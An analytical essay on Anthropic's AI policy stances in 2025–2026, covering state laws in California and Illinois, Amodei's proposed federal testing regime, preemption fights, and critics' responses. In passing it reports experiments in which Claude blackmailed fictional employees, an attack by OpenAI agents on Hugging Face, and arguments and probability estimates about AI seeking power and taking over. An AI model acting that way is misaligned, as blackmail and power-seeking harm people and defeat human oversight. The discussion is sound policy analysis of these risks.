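In October 2025 the White House's David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that the company had long preferred a single federal standard and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's fastest-growing customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

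The exemption is a good answer on start-ups, though it is narrower than Amodei suggests, but it does not address large competitors. Anthropic says SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so the law requires little change from Anthropic and more from a more secretive company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed.

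The advantage seems small, however. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. The law would therefore be a weak tool if Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors.

In the January essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one", meaning that it argues for the same policies whichever party is in power. He also worried about the ties between AI wealth and politics, and his first remedy was that companies "should simply choose not to be part of it".

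On 12 February 2026, 17 days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger protections. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million, with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic could reasonably argue that staying out would have left the other side unopposed. The donation is also compatible with the claim not to be partisan, because the group supports candidates from both parties, but it conflicts with the advice to stay out.

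Anthropic reported in federal filings that it spent a little over $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $720,000 in 2024. Its donation to Public First Action the next year was more than six times the 2025 total.

### Illinois

Anthropic went further in Illinois than it had in California or New York when it opposed SB 3444, a bill backed by OpenAI, in April 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes, including those involving biological weapons, if they published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company's position was consistent with its 2024 letters, in which it expected the threat of liability to make companies write good plans.

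Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined transparency with child protection, and a similar House bill. It also supported SB 315, which left out the child-protection rules and eventually passed. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reported that Anthropic's lobbyist told a Senate committee of this support in May. OpenAI also backed SB 315.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and a state agency, lawmakers clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets, according to Schweikert's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (2026). The House passed the bill 110–0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require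 such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The whistleblower rules and the requirement to file disclosures with the state start in 2027, and the audits and the duty to have a safety framework start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Anthropic's support for compulsory audits went further than the January essay, in which Amodei hopes only that voluntary third-party evaluation might help. Bullock doubts that the Illinois version will work because auditors, whom developers choose and pay, will compete to be lenient, and because the state has no explicit power to write more detailed rules.

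### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

On 10 June 2026, while SB 315 awaited Pritzker's signature, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

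He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computation threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three.

A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government licence and inspection. If a model posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft, hire people to attack their defences, and report safety incidents promptly.

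In his August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules like those in aerospace might make sense in as little as two to three years. He asked for such rules 22 months later.

Amodei explained that the main change since January was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. The company restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Amodei has an interest in describing his product as momentous, but the government also took it seriously. Bullock reports that the White House, after months of dismissing such risks, ordered a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency would help test models' hacking abilities before release.

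Amodei therefore had a good case that cybersecurity met the January essay's condition for stronger rules, which was clear evidence of a danger specific enough to regulate. It is odd that the evidence appeared there, because in January he had treated cyberattacks as less serious than biological attacks, arguing that they kill fewer people and are easier to defend against. For the other risks he offered mostly forecasts. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he later cited as evidence about autonomy, did not happen until July.

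With the wider scope, Amodei in practice relaxed his own condition. A good argument for that scope is that governments would discover through tests whether the other dangers are real, and would block a model only after a bad result. But that argument was just as good in January, when he was still asking legislatures to wait.

### What Anthropic's proposal would do

Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, in the form of a policy framework with several options rather than a draft bill. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties.

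Anthropic's framework is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA has to certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but a developer could release a model without anyone's permission. The developer would publish its own test results with the release and a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. An agency could then act if the paperwork was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could impose fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

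Anthropic presents even these powers only as "possible approaches" and suggests that governments could start with something lighter. One optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The system would then depend heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, it proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would address Bullock's objection to the Illinois audits.

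Anthropic now wanted much more in exchange for preemption of state laws than Amodei had in 2025, when a federal transparency standard would have been enough. It argued that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the specific subjects it regulates, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still face liability under state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's call for Congress to supersede the state rules.

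However, a federal law could meet Anthropic's terms and still replace a state's deadline for reporting incidents with a longer one. The framework gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024. New York allows 72 hours, as did SB 315 when it reached the Senate.

### Preemption and testing by December 2026

In March, the White House had published its own plan to override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that state lawmakers protested. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was a more serious proposal that followed. It would create federal transparency rules and licensed auditors. In return, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would for three years override state laws "specifically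 regulating the development of" AI models.

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that no state agency could match. He still opposes it as written because courts would probably read the preemption clause as covering more than the three states' safety laws, and because a developer might not have to do anything if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. By the standards of Anthropic's framework, the draft overrides too much state law and provides too little enforcement.

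The government showed that it could block a model without a new law. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock notes that Anthropic got no due process. Under the company's proposed framework, it could have appealed quickly to a judge, and the agency would have had to treat equally capable models alike. But a new statute would protect developers only if it also stopped the government from using export controls to bypass it, and the framework does not include that restriction.

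No federal law had displaced the state statutes by early December, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal oversight of testing still relied largely on companies' cooperation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord provides some of the outside scrutiny Amodei asked for in June, but not the legal power to block a model. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

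## How did commentators receive the proposals?

Most reviewers agreed with Amodei that powerful AI is dangerous but disagreed with him about what to do. AI safety researchers thought he asked for too little, a law scholar praised his restraint, and several journalists noted how well the essay suited Anthropic's interests. Nearly all the reviewers are American, and none speaks for a government, a rival company or China. Officials and chipmakers responded mostly during the disputes over state AI laws and chip exports.

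### What comes after transparency?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that the essay slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He welcomed Amodei's willingness to state his views and agreed entirely with him about chip sales. But he thought Amodei had ruled out almost anything that required sacrifice. He called transparency laws a fine place to start but asked where Amodei would go next. He worried that Anthropic would stay reluctant, because it had already used the argument for surgical regulation against SB 1047, a bill he considered surgical.

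In the essay, Amodei answers only that rules should be as strong as the evidence. He gave a fuller answer in June, when he called for binding tests.

Mowshowitz also noticed that Amodei never discusses building the capacity to slow AI down later. A government could learn to count chips and monitor large training runs, and could give an agency emergency powers, without slowing anyone yet. Amodei's reasons for waiting hardly apply to these preparations. They would cost little if the danger proved imaginary, and without them the evidence might arrive before anyone could act on it.

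Mowshowitz said he broadly agreed with two other critics about Amodei's commitment to racing: Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a detailed alternative that Kokotajlo's team has since published. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. The scenario spells out the kind of agreement that Amodei dismissed in January, though it can't show that China would sign.

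Greenblatt wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government would do if it understood the situation as Amodei does from what the present government can be persuaded to do. He guessed that Amodei would favour very strong action, without more evidence of risk, if the political will existed. The essay gives this guess some support, since Amodei writes that people who doubt autonomy risks are mistaken, but that "we should be pragmatic" about how much they will resist. So does his June remark that transparency had felt like all that was possible. A legislator reading the January essay can't tell whether Amodei proposed modest rules because he thought they were the right policy or because he didn't expect to get more. In the latter case, his caution may be partly self-fulfilling, since politicians have little reason to offer more than the head of a leading AI company requests.

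Greenblatt also thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic is dealing adequately with the danger. A reader replied that he hadn't got that impression, because Amodei calls legislation the only solution and says he worries most about society's rules, which suggests serious risk even if the leading company behaves well. But he conceded that, in the essay, legislation is mainly meant to make careless companies act roughly as Anthropic does and to stop competition from getting worse. That would be enough only if Anthropic's current level of effort made its own models safe, and he agreed with Greenblatt that it very plausibly doesn't.

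### Who has to prove what?

Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart's charge that Amodei "flipped the burden of proof". Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, but he was speaking for himself. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario, in which AI is very hard to make safe, might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in that scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In 2026 Amodei made stronger action depend on stronger evidence of danger.

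Amodei hasn't plainly contradicted Anthropic's 2023 position. That position was a rule for the company's own conduct, while he was discussing when a state should coerce other people. A company can hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants the state to impose on everyone. Amodei also keeps something like the old rule for Anthropic, writing that a credible risk is enough for the company "to pay quite significant costs".

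Stewart is more convincing on where the burden should lie. If warning signs are sudden and hard for an AI company to spot, a legislature won't find them any easier to spot. A law does impose costs on companies that doubt the danger, but a company that builds a dangerous model puts people at risk without their consent. For the same reason, regulators make drug companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Amodei himself compared AI models to drugs in June.

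Stewart went further in *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He compared the AI industry's stress on uncertainty to tobacco companies' use of uncertainty to delay action on lung cancer, though he allowed that Amodei might be deceiving himself rather than others. One weakness of the comparison is that tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas Amodei describes experiments in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees.

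### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Amodei defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". Mowshowitz called the word a slur. Amodei blames alarmists for the political backlash, but Mowshowitz blamed it mainly on a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake. He conceded that some advocates had overreached, saying that the letter calling for a pause was a mistake and that several bills had set their computation thresholds too low.

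Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems with aims of their own take over at about 40%. He accepted that some people who share his worries are sensationalist, but objected to Amodei using them to dismiss high estimates in general. Stewart puts the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone at 75%, but told Shapira that he would relax if he thought doom was inevitable. He also found it odd that Amodei warned of a backlash while using labels that encourage one.

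Amodei is fairer at first than his critics acknowledge, writing that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. But he later says many doomers believe that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal. By then he is using "doomer" to describe an argument as well as a tone. He attributes the opposite view, that AI has no source of rebellious impulses, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but he doesn't name anyone who thinks doom is inevitable. Readers therefore can't easily check whether he describes the pessimists correctly.

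Amodei's main objection to arguments that AI will seek power is that they assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says real models have a messy range of humanlike motives. Mowshowitz called this objection a straw man and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who says the number of goals is irrelevant because an AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips.

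A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* thought Amodei had described the pessimists fairly but was wrong to call something they had carefully argued for a "hidden assumption". On this view, an AI that values both paperclips and staples can still behave as if it had one narrow goal. If extra paperclips soon stop adding much value while extra staples keep adding a little, the AI will turn everything else into staples once it has plenty of paperclips.

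This matters for policy because Amodei wants laws to follow evidence, and most of the evidence comes from current models. If dangerous power-seeking appears only in far more capable systems, years of reassuring transparency reports would provide little evidence about it. Greenblatt expects a similar problem, since he thinks that once AI automates AI research, the field could change so quickly that findings about today's models would be only weakly relevant.

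Greenblatt and Mowshowitz also complained that a phrase like "autonomy risks" hides what is at stake. The phrase is bland, but Amodei writes several times about AI exterminating humanity.

### The case for restraint

Stewart saw a dangerous delay in the proposals, but Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, saw a useful rebuke to legislators. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas and wrote his review for Lawfare, thinks states are regulating AI with little idea of what works. For example, legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion apps to remind users that they are using AI, sometimes as often as every hour. Frazier suspects that people would learn to ignore the reminders, and perhaps more important notices too. He wants laws to fund the collection of data on their own effects and to expire unless legislators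 renew them.

Sunset clauses would suit Amodei's approach. He says an honest search for evidence must be able to find that there is no danger, and an expiry date would give legislators a set time to act on such a finding. But if AI keeps improving quickly, a transparency law could expire just when its reports mattered most, and opponents would only have to block its renewal. A compulsory review, like the annual one of SB 53's definitions, would leave the law in force but is easier to ignore.

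Frazier also wants a clearer distinction between powerful AI and everything else, which he calls "Boring AI". He complains that Amodei makes this distinction early but doesn't maintain it, so someone who reads only excerpts might think ordinary software needs the same treatment. Most of 2026's Claude models seem to fall below the 10^26 threshold, which shows how hard it is to write such a distinction into a statute.

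According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. He gives no figures, but wants lawmakers to look at what companies actually experience. SB 53 still imposes a few duties on exempt start-ups, but only if they train frontier models.

In places, Frazier makes Amodei sound less worried than he is. Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", while Amodei wanted transparency laws before anyone had proved the risks. To answer lawmakers who fear the immediate loss of entire jobs, Frazier also cites Amodei's expectation that businesses will take time to adopt AI. But Amodei thinks this delay will "merely buy us time", and he already accounts for it in his forecast of white-collar job losses.

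### How soon, if at all?

Kahn reported that Amodei expects AI as capable as all humans within two years, but Amodei said only that it could arrive that soon. Kahn also checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was 20% to 40%.

Mowshowitz gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Greenblatt gave it about 25% within three years and 50% within eight. Both expect powerful AI later than Amodei does, but they want stronger action because they consider it more dangerous than he does. Their longer timelines weaken the argument for chip controls, which gain a few years at most, and give Amodei's plan to collect evidence first more time to work.

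The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames AI's harms on reckless experiments by laboratories chasing superintelligence. He thinks the laboratories could avoid these harms by making useful products and following common-sense safety protocols. He adds that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research centred on very large language models, not AI progress in general.

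A government could accept all of this and still regulate AI companies, because it wouldn't have to believe in superintelligence to make them more careful. If Newport is right, slowing them down would also do less harm than Amodei fears. But careful experiments would not remove every danger, since Mythos Preview's hacking ability would be dangerous in the wrong hands no matter how responsibly Anthropic had developed the model.

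### An essay that suits its author

Kahn wrote that the essay was as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a call to action, though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. Safety helps Anthropic sell its models, because many of the steps it takes to prevent catastrophes also make the models more reliable and controllable. Kahn noted that Amodei often cites Claude's "constitution", the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, as a defence against various risks. The constitution is also one of the things that set Claude apart from its competitors.

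Quartz called the essay "a positioning statement". Amodei writes that AI is such a glittering prize that civilisation may be unable to restrain it, which he calls a trap. Quartz agreed, but added that he was standing in the trap himself, "collecting revenue". Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* remarked drily that his company would continue to develop AI.

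Quartz overstated its case when it said that Amodei pitches Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud, since he credits some competitors with running classifiers against biological weapons. But the essay contains better evidence of commercial advantage than the journalists cited. Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke up for regulation and export controls. He cites this in reply to people who warned that speaking up would bring unfavourable treatment, but it also suggests that Anthropic's principles have not yet hurt its business much.

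Anthropic would gain from a chip ban or a requirement to run classifiers, but a tax on AI companies would cost it money. That tax is among the vaguest of Amodei's proposals.

UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticized Amodei for treating the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to take part in it. His argument that others would keep racing may be a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but each company that stays in the race also puts more pressure on the rest.

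The library also accused Amodei of dismissing datacenters' water and energy use as "tired old hot-button issues". He uses that phrase for political distractions in general, but elsewhere he does dismiss worries about water, without giving figures. Frazier approved of that dismissal and wanted Amodei to name more issues that waste legislators' time.

### Wealth, work and public ownership

Amodei hopes that taxes and philanthropy can deal with both job losses and the concentration of power. Mowshowitz doubted that they could. He agreed that redistribution could give everyone material abundance, as long as humans stayed alive and in control. But he thought protecting jobs would require outright restrictions, which he disliked. He also didn't think any distribution of wealth would preserve ordinary people's economic leverage. Amodei himself says that democracy depends on this leverage, which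 people have because the economy can't run without them. People living on government payments would lose it if nobody needed their labour, because threatening to withhold that labour would have no effect.

Mowshowitz is right that a tax would not bring this leverage back. It could still reduce the power of the very rich by leaving them less money to spend on influence. But ordinary people would have to rely on votes and courts for protection, and Amodei's economic remedies don't strengthen either.

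Tax Research UK, a British blog, objects to leaving AI governance to markets, which it says reward speed and monopoly but not restraint. It calls for governments to treat AI more like energy or health, with public computing infrastructure, public-interest research and democratic oversight. It also finds the essay weak on care and argues that AI should be judged by human flourishing instead of productivity. It doesn't discuss Amodei's proposed tax. The objection about markets is only partly fair, because Amodei also thinks voluntary action is not enough and asks for legislation, though he never considers public ownership.

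Amodei's fear that governments might turn AI on their own people suggests a reason against public ownership, which would give governments control of the best models. Public computing for researchers would carry less of this risk and could help outsiders check the companies' safety claims.

### Tone towards China

Mowshowitz supported the chip ban but thought an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to bad outcomes. He added that the United States was presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Greenblatt thought Amodei was implying that democracies should use overwhelming power from AI to undermine authoritarian countries, without considering deals that would give those countries a share of the benefits. He argued that this stance encourages them to race harder.

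Greenblatt's reading is fair. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. He writes that he has no animus towards China and admires its people. But the Chinese government decides how hard China races, and it would have no place in the future he describes.

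The tone matters partly because Amodei's hopes for a bioweapons treaty and global safety tests depend on China's consent, as would any pause. Anyone negotiating these measures with Chinese officials would have to persuade them that the United States did not intend to use its lead against their government.
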